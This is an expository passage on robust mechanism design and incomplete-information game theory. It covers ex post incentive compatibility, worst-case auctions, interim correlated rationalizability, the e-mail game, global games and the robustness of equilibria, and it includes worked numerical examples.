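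The planner has a goal, such as giving the painting to the collector who values it most. A *social choice function* f represents this goal by assigning one outcome to each combination of payoff types. A mechanism *interim implements* f on a type space if telling the truth is a best reply for every type, given that type's beliefs, and the outcome is always the one f assigns. ("Interim" refers to when people know their own types but not the others'.) The function is *ex post incentive compatible* if telling the truth would still be best for a player who knew the others' payoff types, as long as the others also tell the truth.

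With private values, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as requiring truth-telling to be a dominant strategy, but the two can differ when one person's information affects another's payoff. Suppose two oil companies each have a survey, and the tract is worth a company's own survey figure plus half its rival's. The company that reports the higher figure wins and pays one and a half times the other's report. If the rival is honest, the profit from winning is the company's own figure minus the rival's, so the company wants to win exactly when its figure is higher. Reporting honestly achieves this, so truth-telling is ex post incentive compatible. It is not dominant, because an honest company can lose money when its rival lies. If company 1 has a figure of 10, and its rival has a figure of 2 but reports 9, company 1 wins a tract worth 11 and pays 13.5.

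### From a belief to a certainty

Bergemann and Morris prove that f is interim implementable on all type spaces if and only if it is ex post incentive compatible. The "if" direction is easy. If reporting truthfully is best against each combination of the others' payoff types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a player assigns to those combinations.

For the other direction, consider an auction of the painting in which each collector reports a value of 1 or 2. The higher report wins, with a coin toss if they are equal. The winner pays 0.8 if she reported 1 and 1.5 if she reported 2. Here is what a collector with value 2 can expect if her rival is honest:

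| Collector with value 2 | Probability that the rival has value 1 | Profit if she reports 2 | Profit if she reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| H' | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| A collector certain of a low-value rival | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The auction works on the naive type space with L and H. It fails when H' joins them, and the last row shows the failure without any averaging. In symbols, the interim constraint compares two expected payoffs, where the expectation is over the others' types. For a type t_i with payoff type θ_i that is certain that the others have payoff types θ_{−i}, the expectation has only one term left:

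**u_i(f(θ_i, θ_{−i}), θ_i, θ_{−i}) ≥ u_i(f(θ′_i, θ_{−i}), θ_i, θ_{−i})**

This is the ex post constraint for the lie θ′_i. For every θ_i, θ_{−i} and lie, there is a type space with such a type, so a function that works on all type spaces must satisfy every ex post constraint. In the example, the winner's profit of 2 − P against a low-value rival must be at least 0.6, so the seller must cut the higher price from 1.5 to 1.4.

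A naive type space whose common prior gives probability one to the second collector having value 1 is enough to get the last row of the table. So a planner who is sure that each payoff type has only one belief, but doesn't know which, is no better off than one who allows for the whole universal type space. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) relies on this fact for its benchmark. It considers a principal who wants a contract to give workers the right incentives under every possible common prior. If the workers report simultaneously and each worker's payoff depends only on her own type, telling the truth must be a dominant strategy.

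Nobody has to be completely certain, either. The 1.5 price already fails for a collector who believes that the rival has a low value with probability above 5/7. In a supplement to their 2005 paper, Bergemann and Morris show that equivalence results also hold for naive type spaces with a common prior that gives every combination of payoff types positive probability. These results hold under conditions that ordinary payments of money satisfy.

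### When the planner accepts several outcomes

So far f has assigned a single outcome to each combination of payoff types. A planner may instead accept several outcomes, and the choice among them can then depend on what people believe. This sometimes lets the planner achieve the goal on every type space even though no ex post incentive compatible rule achieves it.

Suppose Ann is either keen or reluctant to join a project, and Bob is free either early or late. If Ann is reluctant, the planner has to choose outcome e, which she then likes best. If she is keen, the planner accepts two outcomes for each type of Bob, and can't use lotteries:

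| Outcome | When the planner accepts it | Worth to keen Ann | Worth to early Bob | Worth to late Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Ann keen, Bob early | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | Ann keen, Bob early | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| c | Ann keen, Bob late | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d | Ann keen, Bob late | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e | Ann reluctant | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ex post incentive compatible rule has to give keen Ann at least 1 against each type of Bob, since she could claim to be reluctant and get e. It must therefore choose a when Bob is early and c when he is late. But early Bob prefers c to a, so if he knew that Ann was keen he would claim to be late.

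The planner can get round this by letting keen Ann choose between two plans. One leads to a if Bob is early and d if he is late, and the other leads to b if he is early and c if he is late. Bob does best to tell the truth under either plan. If Ann gives probability p to Bob being early, the first plan is worth 2p to her and the second 2(1 − p), and the larger of these is never below 1. So she never wants to pretend to be reluctant, whatever she believes. (If lotteries were possible, the planner could toss a coin between the plans and would not need to consult Ann's beliefs.)

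Equivalence does hold in what Bergemann and Morris call *separable* environments. These include every environment in which the planner accepts only one outcome for each combination of payoff types. They also include *quasi-linear* environments, in which each person's utility rises one-for-one with money, provided payments are unrestricted. In an auction, for example, the planner might care who gets the painting but not who pays what. We can then build an ex post incentive compatible rule. For each value bidder 2 might have, we take bidder 1's payments from a type space in which bidder 1 is certain of that value, and we set bidder 2's payments the same way. We can always combine these payments into a single rule because one bidder's payment doesn't limit the other's.

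Payments that depend only on reported payoff types may not work if the planner has to balance the budget, because the payments must then add up to zero. When people share the cost of a bridge, for example, someone else has to pay for any discount that keeps one person honest, and this may give the person paying a reason to lie. Payments that also depend on reported beliefs can sometimes avoid this problem. Bergemann and Morris find that equivalence fails in some of these budget-balanced environments, so robustness to beliefs doesn't always justify considering only rules that ignore beliefs.

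### Asking people for their beliefs

The 2004 working paper by Bergemann and Morris shows that a planner who needs to know everybody's beliefs can learn them by asking, provided that payoffs are quasi-linear and there are no limits on payments. The only remaining incentive constraints are between types with the same belief about the others but different payoff types.

The planner can use a quadratic scoring rule to get honest answers. A bidder reports a belief r, and if her rival turns out to be of type s, she receives k[2r(s) − Σ r(s′)²], where the sum is over all possible rival types. If her true belief is p, reporting r instead lowers her expected payment by k Σ (p(s) − r(s))². H's and L's probabilities for each type of rival differ by 0.6, so H loses k(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.72k if she imitates L, and the planner can make k large enough to outweigh anything she could gain. H' holds the same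 belief as L, so she loses nothing under the scoring rule by imitating L.

The planner therefore has to use the price to get H' to tell the truth. In the earlier auction, where a winner who reported 1 pays 0.8, let q be the probability that a bidder assigns to her rival having value 1. A collector with value 2 tells the truth if the higher price is at most 2 − 1.2q/(1 + q). The planner can charge H up to 1.80 and H' up to about 1.47, because neither can profitably misreport her belief. The universal type space contains a pair of types with values 1 and 2 for every q, so one such constraint remains for every belief. At q = 1, this is again the ex post constraint, which caps the higher price at 1.40.

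Collector M, whose belief was an average of L's and H's, isn't a problem here. She blocked full extraction because the seller wanted to leave her with no profit, but a planner who only wants honest reports can pay her for them. The payments could become very large, and the result assumes no limit on them.

If the players share a common prior, an even more direct method is for the planner to ask everyone to report it, punish them all if the reports disagree, and otherwise run the best mechanism for the reported prior. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, call this the textbook solution but find it unrealistic to apply literally.

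### A worst-case argument for dominant strategies

A mechanism designed for all type spaces must work even under beliefs that nobody is likely to hold. In *Robust virtual implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) call their reading of Wilson "rather strong" because it puts no restrictions on beliefs of any order. They also cite 2006 work by Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showing that only trivial social choice functions are ex post incentive compatible in a generic class of environments where one person's information affects another's payoff. They reply that many economically important environments fall outside this class, for example because one number describes each person's information.

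Chung and Ely raise a different difficulty, which is that weaker assumptions about bidders' beliefs would seem to lead to more complicated auctions, because a seller who knows less about those beliefs has more reason to ask about them. In the extreme case, bidders would have to report their whole infinite hierarchies. The equivalence theorem doesn't resolve this difficulty, because it covers outcomes that depend only on payoff types, and a seller who wants revenue can usually gain by making payments depend on beliefs as well.

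Chung and Ely consider a seller who trusts her estimate of the distribution of bidders' values, perhaps because she has data from similar auctions, but knows nothing about the bidders' beliefs. She judges each auction by its average revenue under the least favourable beliefs. An auction with dominant strategies earns the same average revenue whatever the bidders believe, and Chung and Ely ask whether any other auction can guarantee more.

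Suppose the seller trusts the table for L and H, in which two equal values have probability 0.4 each and the two unequal combinations 0.1 each. Her best dominant-strategy auction works as follows:

- If both collectors have value 1, a coin toss decides who wins, and the price is 1.
- If only one has value 2, she wins and pays 1.5.
- If both have value 2, a coin toss decides who wins, and the price is 2.

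The auction raises 1.5 on average (0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2). The second-price auction raises 1.4, or 1.6 with the seller's bets.

Chung and Ely look for beliefs under which no auction earns more, to show that no auction guarantees more. They give a bidder with value v the average of the seller's beliefs conditional on each value from v upwards. In this example, collectors with value 2 hold H's belief, and collectors with value 1 think the rival is equally likely to have either value, as M does.

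In one possible bet, a bidder who reports value 1 pays the seller 1 if her rival has value 1 and receives 1 if her rival has value 2. M expects to break even. The seller thinks M's rival has value 1 with probability 0.8, so the seller expects to win 0.6 from M. But H expects to win 0.6 from the bet, so she would report value 1 unless the seller gave her 0.6 for telling the truth. Since the two values are equally likely, the seller's gain from M and loss to H cancel out.

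The seller could offer the reverse bet to make it costly for H to claim value 1. In the dominant-strategy auction H keeps a profit of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and a reverse bet with stakes of 1/6 would let the seller take it. But she would then lose 0.6/6 = 0.1 on average to M, so she would again gain nothing. Every bet on which M breaks even is a multiple of one of these two. Chung and Ely prove that no other change to the auction helps either, so 1.5 is the most any auction can guarantee.

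Their theorem holds whenever the distribution of values is *regular*. The definition uses each bidder's *virtual value*, which is her value minus the cost of the extra profit that selling to her would leave to higher-value versions of herself. A collector with value 1 has a virtual value of 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75 against a rival with value 1, and 1 − 0.4/0.1 = −3 against a rival with value 2. The distribution is regular if a bidder whose virtual value is the highest and at least zero stays strictly ahead when her value rises. With two bidders and two values each, the distribution is regular if each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. Chung and Ely also give an irregular example, with negatively correlated values, in which no beliefs would make a dominant-strategy auction maximize the seller's expected revenue.

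The guarantee depends on the seller treating M as possible. The beliefs of M and H are consistent with each other, since both follow from a table that gives probability 4/7 to two high values and 1/7 to each of the other three cases. But the seller's own table is different, so she must allow for the possibility that all low-value bidders hold a belief that is wrong according to her table. If she were sure that they held L's belief, she could earn 1.6.

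*(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, a comment on Chung and Ely's article, argues that a seller who uses a worst-case criterion can also miss revenue from side bets. Suppose there are three bidders, and bidders 1 and 2 disagree about bidder 3's value. The seller can arrange a bet between them on bidder 3's report and charge a small fee. The bet gives nobody a reason to lie, and the seller loses nothing if they decline it. Her worst case is unchanged, but she sometimes earns more than in the original auction and never less. The theorem therefore shows that a dominant-strategy auction gives the best guarantee, but a seller who also cares about better cases may prefer another mechanism.

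*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) compares the Western literature with a Russian tradition, begun by V. N. Burkov in 1969, that applied worst-case reasoning to payoffs too. Its models historically specified a set of possible types with no probability distribution, and judged a planning procedure by its worst result over that set. Chung and Ely's seller is less cautious, because she uses probabilities for values and the worst case only for beliefs.

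### Knowing something about beliefs

A planner can allow each payoff type a limited set of beliefs, rather than a single belief or every possible one. Georgy Artemov, Takashi Kunimoto and Roberto Serrano took this approach in 2008. In the auction with a low price of 0.8, a seller who allows for every belief can charge at most 1.4 for the higher report. If she knows that no collector with value 2 gives a low-value rival a probability above 0.5, she can charge 1.6. She doesn't need to know or ask which of the remaining beliefs a collector holds.

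Zhang and Zhou generalize Chung and Ely's result to such sets. They ask when a planner who knows the distribution of payoff types, but only a set of possible beliefs for each, can do no better than a mechanism that ignores beliefs. With finitely many outcomes and payoff types, and compact sets of beliefs, two conditions are enough:

- Each set of beliefs is convex, so that if a payoff type might hold either of two beliefs, it might also hold any average of them.
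- In the best mechanism that ignores beliefs, everyone with the same payoff type has the same most tempting deviation, such as claiming the next lower value or staying away.

The first condition lets the planner find a single least favourable belief for each payoff type, like M's belief in the example. The second ensures that one such belief is enough, since the planner has only one temptation to guard against. Zhang and Zhou also apply their approach to votes without payments between two alternatives, and find that generalized majority voting gives the best guarantee when the planner doesn't know what the voters believe about each other.

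In *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions* (2017), Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta use partial knowledge of beliefs to look for payments that make truth-telling an equilibrium and rule out every unwanted equilibrium. In a later paper, they assume that people know their types come from identical distributions but not what the distribution is. If three bidders' values are also independent, bidder 1 expects bidders 2 and 3 to have the same value on average. The planner can charge her an amount proportional to her own report times the difference between theirs. If the others are honest, she expects this charge to be zero whatever she reports, so it doesn't affect her incentive to tell the truth. But it changes how she responds if she expects one of them to lie, and the planner can use it to weaken the mutual support between lies that produces unwanted equilibria.

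## 1989–2007: How rich payoffs make the rationalizable action unique

An auction designer can choose rules that make bidders' beliefs about one another matter less, but most players can't choose the rules, and what they should do may depend on their whole belief hierarchy. Between 1989 and 2007, game theorists showed that if payoffs are rich enough, almost every hierarchy leaves a player with only one rationalizable action. This richness does not reduce the number of hierarchies compatible with a payoff type.

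Much of this work uses one example. Two allied generals each decide whether to attack, and the state θ is a number that measures how weak the enemy is. General 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | General 2 attacks | General 2 does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| General 1 attacks | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| General 1 does not attack | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If a general thinks the other will attack with probability p, she expects pθ + (1 − p)(θ − 1) = θ + p − 1 from attacking and 0 from holding back. She should therefore attack if p is above 1 − θ. Attacking is strictly dominant when θ is above 1, and holding back is strictly dominant when θ is below 0. At θ = 2/5, she should attack only if p is above 0.6. If θ = 2/5 is common knowledge, the generals may both attack or both hold back, each expecting the other to do the same.

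### Which actions a type can justify

To say what a player with a given hierarchy might do, Weinstein and Yildiz use *interim correlated rationalizability* (ICR), a concept that Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, worked out in full. We start with all of a player's actions and delete them in rounds. Let S⁰(t) be the set of all actions of type t. An action is in Sᵏ⁺¹(t) if it is a best reply to some joint distribution over the state, the other players' types and their actions, where this distribution

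- agrees with type t's own belief about the state and the other players' types, and
- gives positive probability only to actions in the other types' sets Sᵏ.

The ICR actions of type t are those in Sᵏ(t) for every k. When θ = 2/5 is common knowledge, no action is eliminated, so both Attack and No Attack are ICR.

"Correlated" means that a player may think the others' actions depend on the state in ways that their types don't explain. Dekel and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states. Player 1 can decline a bet and get 0.6, or take it and get 1 if player 2 plays L in the first state or R in the second, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets the same payoff whatever happens. If each player has one type and player 1 has to treat player 2's action as independent of the state, she expects 0.5 from the bet and declines.

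In a second model, each player has two redundant types. Every hierarchy stays the same, but player 2's type is correlated with the state. Player 1 can then expect player 2's two types to play differently, which makes the bet worth 2/3, so she accepts. Under a rule that requires independence, the prediction therefore depends on types that differ only in their labels. ICR allows the correlation even without the redundant types, so accepting the bet is an ICR action in both models.

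Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same hierarchy always have the same ICR actions, even if they come from different type spaces. The first round of deletion depends only on first-order beliefs. The second depends on a player's beliefs about the state and the others' surviving actions, and hence on second-order beliefs. In general, the first k orders of belief determine which actions survive k rounds. They also show that the ICR actions are exactly those consistent with common certainty that everyone is rational.

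Allowing so much correlation has odd consequences. In another of their examples, two players can make a bet that costs each of them 1 and transfers 3 from one to the other depending on the state. Both think each state has probability 1/2, so they can't both gain on average. Betting is still ICR for both, because each may think that the other bets only in the state where the other will lose. Dekel and colleagues reply that a player who doesn't know what determines her opponent's choice has no reason to treat it as independent of the state. They add that a rule allowing correlation between players but not with the state would be fragile. Adding a third player who knows the state but whose actions affect nobody's payoff would bring the correlation back, because player 1 could believe that player 2's choice is correlated with the third player's.

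ICR's permissiveness is an advantage for Weinstein and Yildiz because if a player has only one action left under ICR, she has the same one left under every stricter version of rationalizability.

### The e-mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) asked whether a large but finite number of statements of the form "I know that you know" is nearly as good as common knowledge. In Weinstein and Yildiz's version, θ is equally likely to be −2/5 or 2/5, and only general 1 learns which. If θ = 2/5, her computer sends general 2 a message. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange stops when one is lost. A general's type is the total number of messages her computer has sent or received, except that general 1 is type −1 if θ = −2/5.

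| State | General 1's type | General 2's type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2/5 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2/5 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2/5 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 2/5 | 3 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 2/5 | 3 | 4 | 1/32 |

The table continues for ever, and the probability halves with each row. Every type except −1 appears in two neighbouring rows, and the upper row is twice as likely as the lower one. Each of these types therefore gives probability 2/3 to facing the type that is one step nearer to the state −2/5. We can now delete actions one type at a time:

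1. Type −1 knows that θ = −2/5, so she holds back.
2. Type 0 gives probability 2/3 to facing type −1. Attacking would then bring her −7/5, and in the other case it brings at most 2/5. She expects at most −0.8 from attacking, so she holds back.
3. Type 1 knows that θ = 2/5, but she gives probability 2/3 to facing type 0. The other general therefore attacks with probability at most 1/3. She would need more than 0.6, so she holds back.
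4. Type 2 gives probability 2/3 to facing type 1 and holds back for the same reason, and so on through all the types.

Type 100 knows that θ = 2/5, knows that the other general knows it, and so on through 100 orders. Her only ICR action is still No Attack. If θ = 2/5 were common knowledge, Attack would also be an ICR action for her.

Weinstein and Yildiz then replace the state −2/5 with 6/5, where attacking is dominant, and leave all the probabilities unchanged. General 1's type −1 now attacks. Type 0 gives probability 2/3 to facing her in the state 6/5, so he expects at least 2/3 × 6/5 − 1/3 × 3/5 = 0.6 from attacking, and he attacks. Type 1 knows that θ = 2/5 and that the other general attacks with probability at least 2/3. Attacking is optimal for her when that probability is above 0.6, so she attacks too, and so does every later type. Type 100 has the same first 100 orders of belief as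 type 100 in the version with −2/5, but her only ICR action is now Attack.

### Noisy signals about the enemy

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found an effect similar to the e-mail game's in a more natural setting, which they called a *global game*. Nature draws θ from a range that includes values below 0 and above 1, and each general i sees a signal x_i = θ + εη_i, where η_i is random noise and ε is small.

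A general whose signal is well below 0 holds back whatever she expects the other to do. Suppose we have already shown that nobody with a signal below some number c attacks, where c is less than 1/2. A general whose signal is c thinks the other's signal is about equally likely to be above or below hers. She therefore thinks the other attacks with probability at most 1/2, so she expects at most c + 1/2 − 1 from attacking, which is negative. She holds back, and so does a general with a slightly higher signal. We can repeat the argument until c reaches 1/2. The same reasoning starting from signals above 1 shows that everyone with a signal above 1/2 attacks.

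At θ = 0.4, both generals therefore hold back, even if ε is tiny and both are almost certain that a joint attack would bring each of them 0.4. No Attack is *risk-dominant* here, which in a symmetric game like this one means it is the best reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, as the noise vanishes, players in any such two-by-two game have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. They argued that this is the equilibrium to select when θ is common knowledge.

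But the choice of equilibrium depends on the kind of noise. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, studied depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank. Leaving it pays r − ℓ, where r measures the return on the bank's investments and ℓ is the share of the other patient depositors who withdraw, so the problem has the same form as the generals'. The depositors have public information about r and their own private signals. If the private signals are precise enough, there is a single equilibrium, in which depositors withdraw if their estimate of r is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the public information, and approaches 1/2 only as the public information becomes negligible.

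Weinstein and Yildiz use this to select either action at θ = 0.4. Let the generals share a public signal y, so that before they see their private signals they think θ is normally distributed around y. Its variance is ε/√(2π), and that of the private noise is ε². As ε shrinks, the public signal becomes more precise too, but more slowly than the private ones. The threshold x̄ then approaches the solution of

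**x̄ = Φ(√π (x̄ − y))**

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If y = 0.4, the threshold is about 0.71, and a general with signal 0.4 holds back. If y = 0.6, it is about 0.29, and she attacks. In both cases, as ε goes to zero, her beliefs at every order approach common knowledge that θ = 0.4.

The public signal has this much influence even though the generals learn almost nothing from it about the enemy. With ε = 0.001, y = 0.6 and a private signal of 0.4, a general estimates θ at 0.4005, only 0.0005 above her private signal. But the two private signals typically differ by only about 0.001, so this shift is large enough that she assigns probability 0.64 to the other general's signal being higher than hers. If generals with higher signals attack, this is enough for her to attack too.

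### The structure theorem

In all these examples, some state makes Attack dominant or some state makes No Attack dominant. Payoff richness requires such a state for every action in the game:

**For every player i and action a_i, there is a state θ* in Θ such that u_i(θ*, a_i, a_−i) > u_i(θ*, a′_i, a_−i) for every other action a′_i and every combination a_−i of the others' actions.**

Here u_i is player i's payoff. For the generals, the three states −2/5, 2/5 and 6/5 are enough. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that the condition holds automatically in a simultaneous-move game if the modeller does not restrict payoffs. Penta describes it as giving up essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, which many later authors thought was too much to give up. Wang and others have had to rework the theory for games with several stages.

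The theorem concerns *finite types*, which belong to some type space with finitely many types and states. If payoffs are rich and a is any ICR action of a finite type t, then a is the only ICR action for every type in some open set that contains types arbitrarily close to t. "Open" and "close" refer to the product topology, so a type is close to t if its beliefs nearly match those of t up to some high order. Because the set is open, a remains the only ICR action after any sufficiently small change to the beliefs of a type in it.

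The e-mail games illustrate the theorem for the generals. The type with common knowledge that θ = 2/5 is finite and has two ICR actions, and we found types close to it that have to attack and others that have to hold back. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens in every finite game with rich payoffs, including games in which the players of the original model are already unsure of the state. They also prove it for all the types in a finite model at once. If each type has two ICR actions, we can freely choose one for each type, and there is a nearby model in which the chosen actions are the only ones left.

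### How the proof works

The proof first deals with ties. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ = 0. A general who is certain that the other will attack is then indifferent between attacking and holding back, and a general who is less certain strictly prefers to hold back. Attack is therefore an ICR action only because of a tie. To break the tie, we change the generals' beliefs so that each gives probability 0.01 to the state 6/5 and 0.99 to the state 0. A general who is certain that the other will attack now expects 0.01 × 6/5 = 0.012 from attacking, so Attack is strictly better. For each action, payoff richness guarantees a state that can break ties in its favour, and the probability on this state can be as small as we like.

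The rest of the proof constructs a ladder of types. To make Attack the only ICR action near common knowledge of θ = 2/5, we proceed as follows:

1. Type A₀ is certain that θ = 6/5, so she attacks.
2. Type A₁ is certain that θ = 2/5 and that the other general is of type A₀. She therefore expects 2/5 from attacking, and she attacks. Her first-order belief is the same as if 2/5 were common knowledge.
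3. Type A₂ is certain that θ = 2/5 and that the other general is of type A₁. She attacks too, and her first two orders of belief are the same as under common knowledge.

Type A_k's beliefs match common knowledge through order k, and Attack is its only action that survives k + 1 rounds of deletion. The same holds for No Attack in a sequence of types N₀, N₁, N₂, … that starts from the state −2/5.

In other cases, an action may be a best reply only if the player is unsure what the other will do. Suppose a player justifies an action by giving probability 0.7 to the other attacking and 0.3 to the other holding back. We can replace this conjecture with a belief that gives probability 0.7 to type A₀ and 0.3 to type N₀. After the first round of deletion, A₀ can only attack and N₀ can only hold back. The new type must therefore hold the conjecture, which was only one of those open to the old type,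 and the action we wanted is her only best reply. Her belief about the state hasn't changed, because we have only divided each state's probability among the other player's types.

We repeat this replacement at higher orders to preserve more orders of belief. At step k, the player's conjecture covers the state and the other player's action and first k − 1 orders of belief. For each combination she thinks possible, the previous step provides a type with those k − 1 orders of belief for whom only that action survives. Putting these types into her belief leaves her first k orders unchanged and determines her action by round k + 1.

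In this argument, payoff richness breaks ties and provides the types at the bottom of each ladder. We construct the types above those by changing beliefs. If each payoff type had only one belief hierarchy, we couldn't replace A₀ with N₀ in any player's beliefs while keeping her lower-order beliefs fixed.

The generals on these ladders hold beliefs that no common prior could produce. A₁, for example, is certain that θ = 2/5 and that the other general is certain that θ = 6/5. But the theorem doesn't depend on such disagreements. Weinstein and Yildiz use a 2003 result by Barton Lipman, which implies that every finite type has types from common-prior models arbitrarily close to it. Because each selected action remains the only rationalizable one after small changes in beliefs, we can replace a type like A₁₀₀ with a nearby one from a common-prior model without changing what she does.

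### Almost every hierarchy has one action

Generic uniqueness now follows. Mertens and Zamir proved that the finite types are dense in the universal type space. By the structure theorem, every finite type has types with a single ICR action arbitrarily close to it. The types with a single ICR action are therefore dense.

The types with a unique ICR action also form an open set. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris showed in 2006 that a small enough change in a type's beliefs can remove ICR actions but never add any. Since ICR always leaves at least one action, if a type has only one, all the types close enough to it have the same one. The types with several ICR actions lie on the boundaries between regions where different actions are unique. In the global game, a general with a signal of exactly 1/2 is on such a boundary. A type with common knowledge that θ = 2/5 is on one too, although we can't see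 this until we add the other states.

The result fails without payoff richness. If 2/5 is the only state in Θ, the universal type space contains a single hierarchy, and a player with that hierarchy has two ICR actions. Rich payoffs therefore make the action unique by adding hierarchies, whereas we would expect fewer hierarchies if rich payoffs determined beliefs.

"Generic" has a topological meaning here, as in some of the results on surplus extraction, and Weinstein and Yildiz caution against concluding that few types have several ICR actions. The result also depends on the product topology, and other authors have proposed topologies in which types are close only if they behave alike. Weinstein and Yildiz chose the product topology because they have in mind an analyst who can learn only finitely many orders of a player's beliefs, with some error. Because types with a single ICR action are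 dense, this analyst can never use such evidence to rule out that the player has only one.

### What an analyst can predict

Suppose an analyst has established that general 1 is certain that θ = 2/5, certain that general 2 is certain of it, and so on through 99 orders. If general 1 is type 99 in the e-mail game with −2/5, she will hold back. If she is type 99 in the version with 6/5, she will attack, and if the state is common knowledge, she could do either. These three types have the same information about payoffs and the same first 99 orders of belief.

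Type 99 in the game with −2/5 drops Attack in round 100, so an analyst who learned 100 orders of her beliefs could predict that she will hold back. But if a player's 100 orders show only certainty that θ = 2/5, the analyst has to consider type 101 in both games. The analyst then still can't tell which action the player will take, even though every hierarchy other than the exceptional ones determines an action.

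The uniqueness is therefore of limited use for prediction. A unique action also doesn't identify a unique hierarchy, because infinitely many hierarchies lead a general to hold back, including those of all the types in the e-mail game with −2/5.

Economists often deal with multiple outcomes by adding a *refinement*, a criterion that rules some of them out. One might predict that the generals will attack at θ = 2/5 because both are better off if they do, or that they will hold back because No Attack is risk-dominant. Weinstein and Yildiz call a prediction robust if it still holds, under the same refinement, in every finite common-prior model whose types are close enough to the original ones. Neither prediction about the generals is robust. In the e-mail game with −2/5, No Attack is the only rationalizable choice, so even a refinement that favours joint attacks has to select it. In the game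 with 6/5, a refinement based on risk dominance likewise has to select Attack.

In general, a prediction of any equilibrium refinement is robust if and only if it is true of all rationalizable strategies. If it is false for one of them, there is a nearby model in which that strategy is the only rationalizable one, so the refinement has to select it. A prediction that is true of all of them remains true in nearby models, because small changes in beliefs don't make new actions rationalizable. The refinement therefore adds no robust predictions to those of rationalizability.

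Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine had already shown in 1988 that small changes in payoffs can make any equilibrium of a complete-information game *strict*, meaning that each player would lose by deviating. Refinements that keep all strict equilibria therefore add no robust predictions. Weinstein and Yildiz's result also covers refinements that reject some strict equilibria, such as risk dominance.

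### Closeness before the players learn their types

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, compare models *ex ante*, before the players learn their types. From this point of view, the e-mail games aren't close to common knowledge, because they give the state 2/5 a prior probability of only 1/2, while the model they are supposed to resemble gives it probability one. Kajii and Morris call an equilibrium of a complete-information game robust if every nearby incomplete-information game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. A game is nearby if the players share a prior and, with probability close to one, each knows that her payoffs are those of the original game.

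This requirement rules out the selection of Attack at θ = 2/5. For Attack to pass from type to type in the e-mail game, each general who knows the state must give probability at least 0.6 to facing the type in the row above. Each row can then be at most two-thirds as likely as the one before, starting from the row with types 1 and 0. Adding up the rows, the probability that both generals know that θ = 2/5 is at most 2/3, which is not close to one. Passing No Attack from type to type requires a probability of only 0.4, so all the rows can be about equally likely. With enough rows, the state −2/5 can be as improbable as we like.

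More elaborate information structures don't help. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if the numbers p_i sum to less than 1, where each player i is willing to play her part whenever she gives probability at least p_i to the others playing theirs. No Attack is therefore robust, since its sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while Attack, with a sum of 1.2, doesn't meet the condition. In almost every two-player, two-action game with two pure equilibria, only the risk-dominant one is robust.

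The public-signal example fails their test for a similar reason. With y = 0.6 and ε = 0.001, a general who receives a private signal of 0.4 has to attack, but that signal is ten standard deviations from its expected value, so she almost never receives it.

Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many situations have no ex ante stage. Two generals may have beliefs about the enemy and about each other that they never drew from a known distribution. The prior in Harsanyi's model is then only a way of writing these beliefs down, and a type's low prior probability is no evidence that a general isn't of that type. To find the prior probability of the state −2/5, an analyst would need to know the entire hierarchy.

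They agree that the ex ante approach is right when there was an earlier stage and the analyst knows something about it. Suppose the analyst gives probability 1/2 to common knowledge that θ = 2/5 and 1/4 to each e-mail game, and then learns that general 2 is certain of θ = 2/5 through ten orders of belief. In either e-mail game, general 2 is type 10 or higher with probability 1/1024, so by Bayes' rule the probability of common knowledge rises to 1024/1025. A refinement can then give a useful prediction, because the types that would contradict it are so unlikely.

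So the disagreement is mostly about which situations economists study. An auction house that has sold thousands of similar paintings can estimate how often bidders have particular beliefs, and Kajii and Morris's approach suits that case well. It is harder to see what those frequencies would be for two governments in an unprecedented crisis.

Kajii and Morris's positive results also depend on the common prior, which makes the players' higher-order beliefs reflect how likely the original payoffs are. Without a common prior, an equilibrium can be robust in Kajii and Morris's sense only if all but one of the players have dominant strategies. Weinstein and Yildiz cite their own 2004 work and a 2005 paper by Daisuke Oyama and Olivier Tercieux for this result. Kajii and Morris also found a three-player game whose only equilibrium is strict but not robust even with a common prior. Their sufficient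 condition for robustness becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows. With ten players, each must on average be willing to play her part even when she thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that all the others will play theirs.

In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) extend this approach to analysts whose model already contains uncertainty and who know the players' hierarchies only approximately. In their leading example, two players want to choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. The states are equally likely and neither player knows anything more, so every combination of actions gives each player 1/2 on average. Morris and Ui add a rare third state in which one player has a dominant action, and link the types in a chain like the one in the e-mail game. Only one equilibrium survives. As the third state becomes less likely,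 the players coordinate correctly almost all the time and earn close to 1, although each still thinks the two original states are about equally likely. In the original model, no equilibrium in which players act independently given their types comes close to this outcome, so Morris and Ui let the analyst's predictions include the kind of correlation between actions and states that ICR allows.

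## 2006–2017: What behaviour reveals about belief hierarchies

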